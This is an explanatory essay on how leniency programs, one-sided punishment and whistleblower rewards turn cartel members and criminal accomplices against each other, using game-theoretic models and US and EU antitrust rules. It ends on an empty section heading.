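# How leniency and one-sided punishment turn accomplices against each other

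## How shared guilt keeps accomplices silent

People who commit a crime together usually end up with proof of one another's guilt, but they can rarely hand it over without convicting themselves. This shared-guilt bond helps to hide bribery, insider trading, mafia killings and cartels, which are secret agreements among competing firms to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Some laws aim to break the bond. A leniency program is a published rule that cancels or cuts the penalty of an offender who reports the offense and gives evidence against the others. More than 50 countries and jurisdictions had adopted some form of it for cartels by 2013, according to Harrington's *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*. The economist Kaushik Basu proposed a different rule for certain bribes, which would punish the official who takes the money and spare the person who pays it.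 Economists disagree about how many crimes such rules prevent rather than just expose, and in some of their models, the rules make illegal deals more stable.

### Why criminal partners need a bond

In 1725 the highwayman John Everet asked an English court to make his partner, Joseph Williams, hand over a fair share of what they had taken on Hounslow Heath and elsewhere. The court threw out the suit as "scandalous and impertinent" and fined Everet's solicitors. Fifty years later Lord Mansfield stated the general principle that "no court will lend its aid" to a claim that rests on an illegal act.

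The rule has limits. In the UK Supreme Court case *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016), Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's shares with inside information. The tip never came, Mirza kept the money, and the court ordered him to return it. But although a court may return a conspirator's stake, it will not award him his share of the proceeds. Cartels are in the same position in Europe, where the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* makes their agreements "automatically void".

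A criminal partnership has to police itself. In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, the economist Spagnolo notes that any member could run away with the money, and that a cartel member can do the equivalent by secretly undercutting the agreed price. Repeated dealing helps discourage this, because a cheat loses future profits and may face a price war. Partners also have to coordinate and keep an eye on each other, and in doing so they collect evidence that a lone thief would take care not to create.

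Evidence that accomplices hold against each other can create trust. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, so that each could ruin the other. Similarly, the boss of a Camorra clan near Naples had every member of a firing squad fire at least one shot so that each man could incriminate the others, as Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) recounts. The story comes from *Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013), which used police wiretaps to map contacts within that clan and within a Russian mafia group in Rome. Members who had shared information about violent acts were in touch more often, and this effect was stronger than that of kinship. However,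 men who already work closely together probably also talk more about violence, so the wiretaps alone cannot establish whether the sharing or the close contact came first.

*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) reports an experiment, which allowed the researchers to control the order of events. In Bologna, 186 students played a game in which two partners could start a venture and a coin toss then decided which of them held the proceeds. Sharing gave each partner €6.50. Running off gave the runner €8.50 and cost the other €1. Students who chose to run off three or more times in eight rounds got the label "hawk". In later rounds, some students could pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on a partner known to be a hawk. Without the penalty, hawks mostly cheated each other. With the penalty, pairs of hawks who had both chosen to reveal their label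 cooperated about as often as the honest players did. But few hawks saw this advantage, and they revealed their label less often when the penalty was available than when it was not.

The bond holds only if the authorities are unlikely to discover the offense on their own but reliably punish it once somebody informs them. Without reliable punishment, the threat to inform is empty. Gambetta and Przepiorka add that the bond can fail when the police arrest one partner and offer leniency for evidence against the others.

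Informing cost a student in their experiment fifty cents, but the penalty in most joint crimes is much heavier. A robber who reports his own robbery, for example, normally goes to prison. The rules below are meant to reduce that penalty. Reducing it may not always help the authorities, because an accomplice who can report with little punishment can also threaten to report a partner who breaks their deal.

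### When confessing pays

An accomplice who compares the two courses will confess if

s + R + G − W < pF.

The left side is the loss from confessing. In it, s is the penalty that remains after confessing, R is the harm from retaliation by the others, G is the income the accomplice gives up beyond what capture would probably have taken anyway, and W is any reward. The right side is the expected loss from staying silent, which is p, the chance of being caught anyway, times F, the full penalty. All losses and rewards are in the same units, and the accomplice treats a one-in-five chance of losing 10 the same as a certain loss of 2.

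The core of this inequality is standard. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) models two offenders who have already committed a crime. In this model, an offender who expects the other to keep quiet reports if the reduced fine is no higher than the expected fine from silence. Retaliation and lost income count against reporting in the same comparison, and rewards count in its favor.

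Suppose that F = 10 and p = 0.2, so that an accomplice who stays silent faces an average penalty of 2. If confession earns no discount, confessing brings a penalty of s = 10, and shared guilt keeps the accomplice silent. More policing would not make confession more attractive than silence, because even at p = 1 the accomplice would face 10 either way.

Now suppose the law cancels the confessor's penalty, so that s = 0. If retaliation and lost income together come to 1, the accomplice loses 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent, and so confesses. If they come to 3, full immunity is not enough, and the accomplice stays silent unless somebody pays a reward above 1.

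Reducing s to zero is hard. A firm that rigged bids for a public contract may also have bribed the official in charge. FREE Policy Brief's *Expanding Leniency to Fight Collusion and Corruption* (2016) points out that immunity from the antitrust authority can leave the firm open to prosecution for the bribe. If that risk is worth 3, the firm in the example keeps quiet even if it has nothing to fear from its partners. R can be large outside organized crime too. Spagnolo cites case studies in which whistleblowers had trouble finding work and lost friends, and sometimes family.

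The inequality leaves out conscience, which can lead an accomplice to confess, and loyalty, which can keep an accomplice silent. It probably fits price-fixing managers better than it fits brothers in a clan.

### When each fears the other

So far p has been a fixed number, as if only the police could expose the crime. But a partner's confession exposes it too. Harrington's model makes the simplest assumptions about this: one confession convicts the silent partner for certain, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. Under a first-in rule, only the first offender to report gets full immunity. Two accomplices who confess together therefore expect a penalty of 5 each, plus retaliation and lost income. With the numbers above and no reward, one accomplice faces these costs:

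| The accomplice's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 10 |
| Confess, if R + G = 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Confess, if R + G = 3 | 3 | 8 |

When R + G = 1, each accomplice loses less by confessing, whatever the partner does. Both therefore confess and lose 6 each, although they would have lost only 2 each by keeping quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a form of game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner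 does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off than if neither had confessed.

When R + G = 3 instead, an accomplice who trusts the partner to stay silent prefers silence, which gives 2 rather than the 3 from confessing. One who expects the partner to confess prefers to confess, which gives 8 rather than the 10 from silence. Mutual silence and mutual confession are both stable, so this is a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each accomplice expects the other to do.

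Let q be the probability that the accomplice assigns to the partner's confessing. The chance of being caught then rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8q, and the expected loss from silence rises to 2 + 8q. The expected loss from confessing also rises, because the partner may confess first, but it rises more slowly, with s increasing to 5q. The accomplice therefore confesses if 5q + 3 < 2 + 8q, which holds when q is above one third. An accomplice who would stay silent if the only risk were detection by the police will confess if there seems to be an even chance that the partner will.

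The partner can make the same calculation, and this begins to weaken their bond. Harrington distinguishes a "prosecution effect", the fear that the authorities will convict without help, from a "pre-emption effect", the fear that a partner will confess first. A tougher authority directly strengthens the first fear. Each accomplice then has more reason to expect the other to confess, which gives them further reason to confess themselves, and so on.

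It is less clear how far distrust can work on its own. Harrington assumes that firms settle on the outcome that is best for them jointly, so in his model nobody confesses when there is no risk of outside detection. But in the laboratory, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* that high fines combined with leniency deterred strongly even without that risk. Landeo and Spier's theory yields a coordination game when discounts are small and mostly a prisoner's dilemma when they are large, yet in the experiment *Ordered Leniency* both sizes of discount led people to report promptly.

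### Four ways to change the terms

Governments can act on different parts of the inequality, and at different times.

**Leniency announced in advance** lowers s, and potential offenders know this before they act. Spagnolo considers this what is new about antitrust leniency, since prosecutors have traded mercy for testimony for centuries. A plea bargain comes after the police have found a suspect, and its terms depend on the prosecutor. A leniency program covers anyone who meets its conditions, including members of undiscovered cartels. Certainty matters because an accomplice who cannot predict s has to allow for a bad outcome. The US Department of Justice's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program* stresses that a firm that meets the requirements before any investigation receives immunity automatically.

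The Department calls its policy an "Amnesty Program", but an **amnesty** in the stricter sense is a pardon that comes after the offense and that offenders could not count on when they acted. It also lowers s, but only for crimes that have already happened. Spagnolo notes that in the simplest models of leniency, only a program that takes everybody by surprise produces any reports. Cartels that formed under the old rules break up, while firms that know the new rules either never form a cartel or form one that can withstand them. A surprise works once, however, and offenders who come to expect regular pardons will count on a lighter punishment when they consider the next crime.

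Under **asymmetric punishment**, the law punishes one party to an illegal deal heavily and the other lightly or not at all, so F changes for one side only. Basu proposed this for bribes. The favored party can report without incriminating itself. This removes the shared guilt from the start, but it also removes the fear of punishment. If F is zero for the person who paid the bribe, pF is zero too, and the condition shrinks to R + G < W. Someone who faces any retaliation then needs a reason to report, such as a reward or getting the bribe back. Leniency instead keeps everyone under threat and lets one person escape it by reporting.

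**Whistleblower rewards** raise W by paying an informant on top of any immunity. They can outweigh the retaliation and lost income that immunity alone does not offset. Spagnolo proposes paying them out of the other offenders' fines, so they need not cost the public anything, and keeping them below the total of those fines, so that a gang cannot profit by taking turns reporting itself. In the example with R + G = 3, a reward of 2 leads an accomplice to confess despite trusting the partner, and the partner's fine of 10 covers the reward.

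### Detecting crimes and deterring them

Spagnolo argues that a leniency policy should be judged mainly by how many offenses it prevents, because prevention spares society both the harm and the cost of prosecution. Confessions reveal offenses already committed, and their number can rise while deterrence weakens, or fall while it strengthens.

Before the crime, the pair with R + G = 1 must decide whether to commit it. Without leniency, they expect to stay silent and lose 2 each, so they go ahead if the crime is worth more than 2 to each of them. Under a first-in rule, they foresee that both will confess and lose 6 each, so they no longer commit crimes worth between 2 and 6. They still commit crimes worth more than 6, but these now come to light.

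Suppose instead that every confessor receives leniency, not just the first. Both still confess, but now each pays only 1. Crimes worth between 1 and 2, previously too risky, become attractive, so more offenses occur even though the authorities learn of every one. Similarly, in Landeo and Spier's model, two offenders who both report are better off than if both had kept quiet, provided the average discount is generous enough.

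A jump in confessions or convictions is weak evidence that leniency works. After the United States made its program more generous in 1993, applications rose more than tenfold. Spagnolo thinks it plausible that the change made cartels rarer, but he points out that the figures would also fit an increase in the number of cartels, and that a program that deterred every cartel would leave nothing to prosecute. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, derive plausible conditions under which a leniency program results in more cartels, so an evaluation has to estimate how many cartels remain hidden as well as count those that confess.

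## The rules of antitrust leniency programs

The penalty s that a price-fixing firm still faces after confessing depends on who else has applied for leniency, what evidence the firm can supply, and whether its customers sue. The United States adopted the first leniency program for cartels in 1978, and many other countries have since borrowed from it.

### One applicant's path through the US program

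Suppose a lawyer at a cardboard box company finds text messages in which its sales managers agree on prices with two rivals. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, makes this a crime. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more if the court bases the fine on twice the gain or loss, and a manager faces up to ten years in prison. The company can escape prosecution if it goes to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before its rivals do and meets the conditions in *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the department's manual for federal prosecutors.

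The lawyer first asks for a **marker**, which holds the company's place in line. To get one, the lawyer must name the company, report some evidence of a criminal violation, and describe the product precisely enough for the Division to check whether the place is still available. A few text messages would probably be enough evidence. While the company holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. Without markers, the company would have to confess before it knew how far the cartel extended, or risk losing leniency to a rival while its lawyers were still reading emails.

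Next, the company interviews its staff, collects documents and hands over enough evidence to earn a conditional leniency letter. It has to confess as a company, since confessions from a few managers do not count. It must also cooperate fully, try to compensate the victims and improve its compliance program, and it must not have been a ringleader. The Division has also started to require testimony before grand juries and at trial, according to *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment* (Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues, 2025).

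The final letter normally comes only after the Division has finished its cases against the other cartel members, which can take years. Until then, the company has only a conditional promise in return for the evidence it gave prosecutors against itself. The Division tried to take back such a promise in 2004, when it revoked the leniency of Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company it accused of staying in a cartel after discovering it. Prosecutors later indicted the company, but a federal judge dismissed the charges in 2007.

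Staff get the best terms under Type A leniency, which applies if the company reports the cartel before any investigation has begun and before the Division has heard of it from another source. The company's current directors, officers and employees then also avoid prosecution if they cooperate. The managers who fixed the prices usually know the most about the cartel, and few would help their employer confess if they expected to go to prison.

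A company that doesn't qualify for Type A leniency may still qualify for Type B. It must be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence that would probably lead to its conviction. The Division must also decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, given the company's role, its criminal record and when it came forward. If the company qualifies, the Division can choose whether to protect its staff.

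### Coming second

If one of the other box makers calls the next morning, it cannot get a marker. The US program has no fixed discount for second place. The second firm can plead guilty and offer evidence, and prosecutors will usually recommend a lower fine in return, but the firm will still have a criminal conviction. Its managers are in a worse position than the first firm's because, outside the leniency policy, the Division protects individuals as part of a company's settlement "only in extraordinary circumstances". If a guilty firm refuses to settle before trial, the Justice Department considers an indictment typically warranted, even if the firm disclosed the offense voluntarily.

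Under **amnesty plus**, which the Division now calls Leniency Plus, a firm that is too late to win leniency for one cartel can report another. For example, a company that fixed the price of boxes may also have fixed the price of paper bags. If it is the first to report the bag cartel, it gets immunity for bags, and prosecutors also recommend a further reduction in its fine for boxes.

A firm that hides the second cartel risks a heavier penalty later. Bridgestone, the Japanese tire maker, pleaded guilty in 2011 to fixing the price of marine hose but did not reveal that it had also fixed the prices of rubber car parts. When it pleaded guilty to that offense in 2014, it agreed to pay $425 million, and the Department said its earlier silence had affected the amount. Amnesty plus therefore puts pressure on cartels that nobody is investigating yet, if they share a member with one that has just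 collapsed.

### How the US rules changed

The 1978 program offered much less certainty. Prosecutors decided case by case whether to spare a firm that came forward, and no firm could apply once an investigation had begun. A firm thinking about confessing could not predict s, and it lost the option to apply just when its chance of conviction, p, began to rise.

In 1993 the Division replaced this with the Justice Department's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, which set out six conditions for firms that reported before an investigation began. The first firm to meet them automatically received immunity, as did any of its staff who cooperated. The Division also made leniency available to firms that reported after an investigation had begun. A subpoena to one cartel member, which under the old rules had ended any hope of leniency, could now lead all the members to compete to report first.

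A year later the Division added a policy for individuals. An employee who reports a cartel that the Division does not know about can get immunity without the employer's help, again unless the employee was a ringleader. A sales manager could now confess without first persuading the board to, and a board that preferred to stay silent had to consider whether one of its managers would report the cartel.

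According to *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022), the corporate policy then stayed the same for almost three decades. In April 2022 the Division added two duties, which it announced in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. An applicant must now report promptly after it discovers the offense and take steps to avoid repeating it. Previously, a company that found a cartel in its sales department could wait to see whether anybody else was likely to confess, and ask for a marker only when the danger grew. Jonathan Kanter, who then headed the Division, warned companies against "sitting on their hands". But the duty to report promptly may backfire with companies that have already waited, because a company whose lawyers believe it has missed the chance of leniency has one more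 reason to keep quiet.

### The European program

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's antitrust rules, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual sales, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Managers therefore have less personal reason to push for a confession than American managers do, although some member states have criminal penalties.

The Commission published its first leniency notice in 1996 and rewrote it in 2002 and 2006. The main difference lies in what the first firm could count on:

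| Applicant | Fine reduction under the 1996 notice | Fine reduction since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| First to report, before an investigation | 75 to 100 percent | 100 percent |
| First to report, after an investigation has begun | 50 to 75 percent | 100 percent, if the Commission could not otherwise prove the cartel and nobody already has immunity |
| Later applicants | 10 to 50 percent | 30 to 50 percent for the first, 20 to 30 percent for the second, up to 20 percent for the rest |

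Under the 1996 notice, a firm learned the exact reduction in its fine only when the Commission issued its final decision, often years after the confession. European applicants thus faced much the same uncertainty as American ones had before 1993. Since 2002, the Commission has confirmed conditional immunity in writing near the start of the process. Firms that apply after the first must provide evidence that adds significantly to what the Commission already has, and those that do so earlier get larger reductions.

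The 2006 notice kept these percentages. It specified what information an applicant must supply and introduced a marker, which the Commission may grant or refuse. It also formalized a procedure for oral confessions, because plaintiffs in American courts might have demanded a written one and used it against the firm.

In July 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.93 billion for coordinating prices and the timing of new emission technologies over 14 years. A fifth member of the cartel, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had reported the cartel. Volvo/Renault received a 40 percent reduction for cooperating, Daimler 30 percent and Iveco 10 percent, while DAF received none. All four also received a separate 10 percent reduction for settling the case.

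Published reductions for later applicants help the Commission collect evidence from several members, which is useful when the first firm knows only part of what the cartel did. But a firm that can expect to save up to half of its fine by coming second has less reason to race to confess and, as when every confessor receives leniency, less to fear from joining a cartel. The American approach keeps a wider gap between the rewards for coming first and second, but it makes it harder for the second firm to predict what it will get for cooperating.

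### What the customers can still claim

A company with immunity from prosecution or fines still owes damages to the customers it overcharged. Suppose each of the three box makers overcharged its customers by $30 million. Victims of a US cartel can claim three times their losses, here $270 million, and can collect the whole amount from any one member. That member cannot make the others contribute. Until 2004, a company with full immunity from prosecution still faced this risk, and its confession made the cartel easier to prove.

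The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 limits the damages owed by a company that receives leniency and gives the plaintiffs satisfactory cooperation. That company owes only the actual losses on its own sales, or $30 million in the example. The other two companies remain responsible for the rest of the $270 million. The law also made silence riskier by raising the maximum prison term from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine under the Sherman Act from $10 million to $100 million. Congress made the limit on damages permanent in 2020.

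Even the reduced bill can discourage a confession, because a cartel that nobody discovers pays no damages. If the chance of being caught is one in five and each member pays triple damages only to its own customers, a box maker that stays silent can expect to pay $18 million on average. One that confesses should expect to pay close to the full $30 million. Damages alone therefore favor silence, unless the company fears that it will also have to pay for its partners. If the plaintiffs might collect all $270 million from it, its expected bill from silence could rise to $54 million. Fines and prison terms also favor confessing, but they have to outweigh any remaining gap in damages.

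European victims can claim their actual losses with interest, but not triple damages. A 2014 EU directive protects a firm with immunity from paying for the whole cartel. The firm must compensate its own direct and indirect customers or suppliers, but other victims can claim from it only if they cannot get full compensation from the other members, which may happen if those members go bankrupt. The directive also bars courts from ordering the disclosure of leniency confessions, although claimants can use the Commission's published decision to establish that the cartel existed. The UK's Road Haulage Association sued MAN along with other truck makers on behalf of truck buyers, even though MAN had immunity.

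### Paying employees to report

In July 2025 the Antitrust Division started a program to pay people who report cartels. Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2025) describes it as the first program to pay people who help prosecute antitrust crimes, though some other countries already paid for information about cartels. The Division runs it with the US Postal Service because the law already allowed rewards for reporting crimes that affect the mail. An informant can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money collected if it totals at least $1 million.

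The Division announced the first whistleblower payment on January 29, 2026, in the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars, had bought another auction platform in November 2020. Employees of that platform were rigging bids with employees of a second company. They showed their partners other buyers' confidential bids, agreed on the most either company would offer for certain cars, and used software to place fake bids under the names of real dealers when they resold the cars. EBLOCK did not act immediately to stop the scheme, which continued until February 2022. The company agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deal that postpones prosecution, and the informant received $1 million, about 30 percent of the fine.

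The link to the mail was slight, since the conspirators had only mailed some documents. Ryan Tansey, a former Division official who helped launch the program, concludes in King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) that the postal requirement will exclude few cases. He expects awards in the largest cases to reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

Such sums can set employees against their employer. Suppose a sales manager at the box company hears that its lawyers have found the text messages. If the manager reports before the company does and the case brings in $100 million in fines, the reward could be between $15 million and $30 million. But the program pays only for information given voluntarily, so someone who has received a personal subpoena is too late. Anyone whose employer already holds a marker is probably too late as well, because the employer's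 application obliges its staff to cooperate.

The company has its own reasons to report quickly. Once the manager has told the Division about the cartel, the company can no longer qualify for Type A leniency, which would have automatically protected the rest of its staff. If the manager also obtains individual leniency, the company may get none, because the Division grants leniency to only one applicant per conspiracy. A manager who took part in the cartel can still collect a reward, unless they were a ringleader, but the reward does not itself bring immunity. A guilty employee who comes forward after the Division has learned of the cartel has to negotiate for protection separately, although King & Spalding's article argues that prosecutors would have little reason to refuse it.

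Several informants can share up to 30 percent of a fine, and an employee can qualify for a share even during an investigation by explaining coded messages or identifying new participants. If an employee reports internally first and then goes to the Division within 120 days, the Division treats the date of the internal report as the date of disclosure. A company that receives such a report therefore has a strong reason to decide quickly whether to ask for a marker.

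In March 2026, a Division official said that whistleblower rewards complement the leniency program and do not displace it (Koenig, 2026, *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says*). That is plausible, since each employee who might report makes it riskier for the company to stay silent. Another official, Omeed Assefi, described a "frenzy" of new reports in the rewards program's first eight months (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program*). However, Assefi was promoting the program, and many of the tips could lead nowhere.

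The Division does not appear to have announced another antitrust award by early December 2026. Informants have no guarantee of payment even if their tips succeed. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, wants Congress to make antitrust rewards mandatory and let informants enforce them in court.

Informants must also wait for their reward until the government collects a fine. On October 20, the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate program for health care fraud and fraud on government benefits that addresses this delay. It pays informants $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges, and they remain eligible for larger rewards later. Experts quoted in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* warn that the added pressure to investigate and report quickly could backfire on some companies.

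## When the offer of leniency breaks a cartel in theory

The two accomplices in the earlier examples had already committed their crime and only had to decide whether to confess. Cartel members have to keep colluding month after month, even though each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. Leniency strengthens that temptation, because a firm can now undercut its partners and report them at the same time. But it also reduces the penalties if the whole cartel confesses, and firms that expect lower penalties may be more willing to collude.

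### A cartel of two firms

In *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, Chen and Rey (2012) weigh these effects in a model of two identical firms. Each firm earns B per period if both keep their prices high, and nothing if they compete. A firm that secretly undercuts its partner takes the whole market and earns 2B that period. The partner finds out at the end of the period and never colludes again, so the cheat earns nothing from then on. Both firms value a dollar in the next period at d dollars today, where d is less than 1.

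Without an antitrust law, keeping the agreement is worth B + dB + d²B + …, or B/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 2B. Collusion can therefore last only if d is at least one half. Chen and Rey assume d is above one half.

Now suppose that each period's agreement leaves evidence, which disappears when the period ends. An antitrust authority finds it with probability p and fines each firm F. A firm that undercut its partner still has to pay, because it took part in the agreement. If neither firm has cheated, they can start colluding again in the next period. A loyal firm then expects B − pF in every period, while a cheat expects 2B − pF once. The cartel survives if

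(B − pF)/(1 − d) ≥ 2B − pF,

which simplifies to

B ≥ dpF/(2d − 1).

If d = 0.8, p = 0.2 and F = 100, this threshold is 26.7, so firms that could each earn 30 per period from collusion can sustain a cartel, but firms that could earn only 25 cannot. More profitable cartels are more stable because the fine is the same in every industry, while the future profit a firm loses by cheating grows with B. A higher threshold means fewer cartels, so Chen and Rey look for the leniency program that raises it most.

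### Cheating and reporting together

Let q now stand for the share of the fine that the authority forgives the first firm to report. Full immunity means q = 1, and q above 1 means the firm also receives a reward. The reporting firm pays (1 − q)F and its partner pays F.

A firm that has just undercut its partner has no further use for the cartel. It will report if doing so costs less than the expected fine from silence, which requires q to be above 1 − p. In the example, a discount of 80 percent or less changes nothing. With a larger discount, cheating brings in 2B − (1 − q)F, and the cartel survives only if

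B ≥ [p − (1 − d)(1 − q)]F/(2d − 1).

Full immunity raises the threshold profit from 26.7 to 33.3 per period. If two firms could each earn 30 per period by colluding, loyalty would bring each firm 10 per period after the expected fine of 20, which is worth 50 in total. Without leniency, a firm that cheats gets 60 minus the expected fine, or 40, so both firms stay loyal. With full immunity, a firm that cheats keeps all 60. Each firm can foresee that the other would cheat, so the cartel never forms and the authority never receives a report.

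### Colluding and confessing

A reward would make cheating even more attractive, but it would also give the firms a reason to confess together. They could agree to fix prices, both rush to report at the end of the period, and start again in the next. Each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay (1 − q/2)F. Neither gains by holding back its report, since it would then pay the full fine. And a firm that cheats on the price gets no advantage in the race, because its partner is about to report anyway. This "collude and report" strategy works if

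B ≥ d(1 − q/2)F/(2d − 1).

Generosity lowers this threshold while raising the one for silent collusion. Some form of cartel survives if B is above either of them:

| Share of the fine forgiven (q) | Silent collusion survives above | Collude-and-report survives above | Some collusion survives above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no leniency) | 26.7 | 133.3 | 26.7 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 80.0 | 26.7 |
| 1 (full immunity) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
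| 4/3 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.6 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |

The authority deters most cartels where the two thresholds meet, at

q = (1 − p)/(1 − d/2).

In the example this is 4/3, which means full immunity and a reward of 33.3. If q is above 2(1 − p), which is 1.6 in the example, leniency helps cartels, because the firms lose less by reporting every time than they would expect to pay in fines if they stayed silent. The best q falls as p rises, because an authority that often finds cartels on its own can tempt a firm to cheat with a less generous offer. Rewards are worth paying only if p is less than d/2.

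Even at the best q, the cartels that remain do not report to the authority. Firms with a B above 44.4 could collude and report, but they would expect to pay 33.3 per period instead of 20, so they prefer to stay silent. In a laboratory experiment by Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent that Chen and Rey cite, nobody used the collude-and-report strategy when q was 1, but more than 70 percent of the players did so in every period when q was effectively 1.8.

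The model supports the first-in rule. If both firms received the same discount, each would pay (1 − q)F after reporting together. Any discount large enough to tempt a cheating firm to report would then also make joint confession cheaper than silence, and the authority would do better offering no leniency. But a smaller discount for the second firm can be harmless. If the first firm pays nothing and the second pays half, as it may under the European Commission's rules, each expects to pay 25 when both report. The collude-and-report threshold then falls from 66.7 to 33.3, the same as the threshold for silent collusion under full immunity. In this example, a discount above 50 percent for the second firm would weaken deterrence.

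### Firms that come back

Refusing leniency to repeat offenders, as Greece did when Chen and Rey wrote, is an obvious defense against repeated confessions, but in their model it makes leniency useless. Firms that could earn 30 each per period by colluding do so once, report together and expect to pay 50 each, losing 20 each. But they no longer qualify for leniency, so neither can threaten the other with a confession at a reduced penalty. From the next period on, they can collude as safely as if the program did not exist, and those later profits are worth 40 to each firm today. A firm that cheated in the first period would get 60 − 50 = 10, while a loyal one can expect 40 − 20 = 20.

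Watching the industry after a confession works better. If exposure stops the firms from colluding for just one period, the best q in the example rises to about 1.5 and the threshold rises from 44.4 to about 58. The authority can offer more because supervision always hurts firms that collude and report, but hurts silent cartels only when the authority finds them.

In Chen and Rey's model, evidence lasts for one period, so firms never have much to confess. *Cartel dynamics and Leniency policy* (Alventosa, Ordóñez-de-Haro and Rodero Cosano, 2025) instead models liability that builds up over time. The fine is a share of all undiscovered profits from collusion, and firms remain liable even after they stop colluding. Each further period adds the same profit but puts a larger sum at risk. Eventually, it becomes profitable to report the cartel, accept a reduced fine and begin a new cartel with a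 clean record. The firms can't be fined again for the old cartel because of the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offense.

Fear of coming second shortens these cycles. Suppose that the first firm to report pays nothing, that firms caught without reporting lose 90 percent of their accumulated profits, and that the authority catches them with probability 0.2 per period. Without that fear, the cartel would last about four periods before the firms found it worthwhile to report and clear their records. But a firm that expects its partner to report in the fourth period may prefer to report in the third, and the partner can anticipate that too. This reasoning shortens the cartel to three periods if the second firm to report loses 30 percent of its profits, and to one period if it loses 60 percent. In either case the firms start colluding again immediately.

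An authority that measured only how long cartels last could mistake a series of short ones for success. But the model makes restarting easy by assuming that fines never exceed the profits from collusion and that the authority does not watch the industry more closely after a confession. Chen and Rey's result on supervision suggests that changing the second assumption alone would make the strategy much less attractive.

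### After an investigation begins

The US program of 1978 closed to applicants once an investigation had begun. Motta and Polo (2003) argue in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* that this rule removes the program's main source of confessions. In their model, an authority opens investigations at random and must then spend time and staff proving each case. Suppose it investigates a cartel with probability 0.4 and wins half of its cases without a confession. When the firms decide to collude, their chance of conviction is 0.2. Until an investigation opens, they learn nothing that changes this chance, so they stay silent. Once it opens, the chance rises to 0.5 and a confession may become worthwhile.

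Chen and Rey, by contrast, find that offering some leniency before an investigation always helps. The disagreement comes largely from how the models treat a firm that undercuts the cartel. Motta and Polo assume that such a firm is no longer guilty, so immunity is worth nothing to it. Chen and Rey assume that it remains liable for having made the agreement, so immunity makes undercutting more profitable. This is closer to American law, which treats the agreement itself as the crime. Motta and Polo acknowledge that early leniency might work if fines grew as a cartel aged, or if more cautious managers took over.

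Chen and Rey also find that leniency should often remain available after an investigation opens, provided the authority would be unlikely to win without help. If firms care less about the future, with d at or below two thirds, investigations must also be frequent for this to hold. When the authority is unlikely enough to win without help, the discount should be larger after an investigation opens than before. Existing programs generally offer a smaller discount after an investigation opens, or the same discount in both cases.

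Late leniency weakens deterrence, because firms deciding whether to collude expect lower fines if they plan to confess once investigated. Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with enough staff to deter cartels with full fines should not offer leniency. An authority with fewer staff may still gain from it, because confessions end investigations sooner and free staff to open new ones. In that case, the best policy is to cancel the fine completely. But if the authority has so few staff that firms do not expect it to win without a confession, nobody confesses.

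Motta and Polo's main model gives the same discount to every firm that cooperates, and they report that an earlier version did worse when only the first firm could get the discount. They want existing cartels to confess together, which is easier if every firm's fine is reduced. Chen and Rey support the first-in rule because they want to stop cartels from forming, which is harder when all the members can confess together and pay reduced fines.

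Harrington (2008), in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, lets the chance of conviction change over time. When it rises far enough, collusion collapses and the firms race to report. Harrington separates three effects of leniency on a cartel. A firm that cheats on the cartel can escape the fine, which makes collusion less stable. The members may pay less in fines when the cartel ends, which makes collusion more attractive. And because only one firm can win the race to report, the others may pay more than if everyone had kept quiet.

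Two firms that race for full immunity from a fine of 100 expect to pay 50 each. If the authority had a 30 percent chance of convicting them without a confession, the race raises each firm's expected fine from 30 to 50. If it had a 70 percent chance, the race lowers the expected fine from 70 to 50. This is one reason to limit when firms can get amnesty, as Harrington recommends. However, he finds that amnesty can be worthwhile even when the authority would very probably convict the firms anyway, and that under plausible conditions the first firm to confess should pay nothing.

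### Paying the first firm

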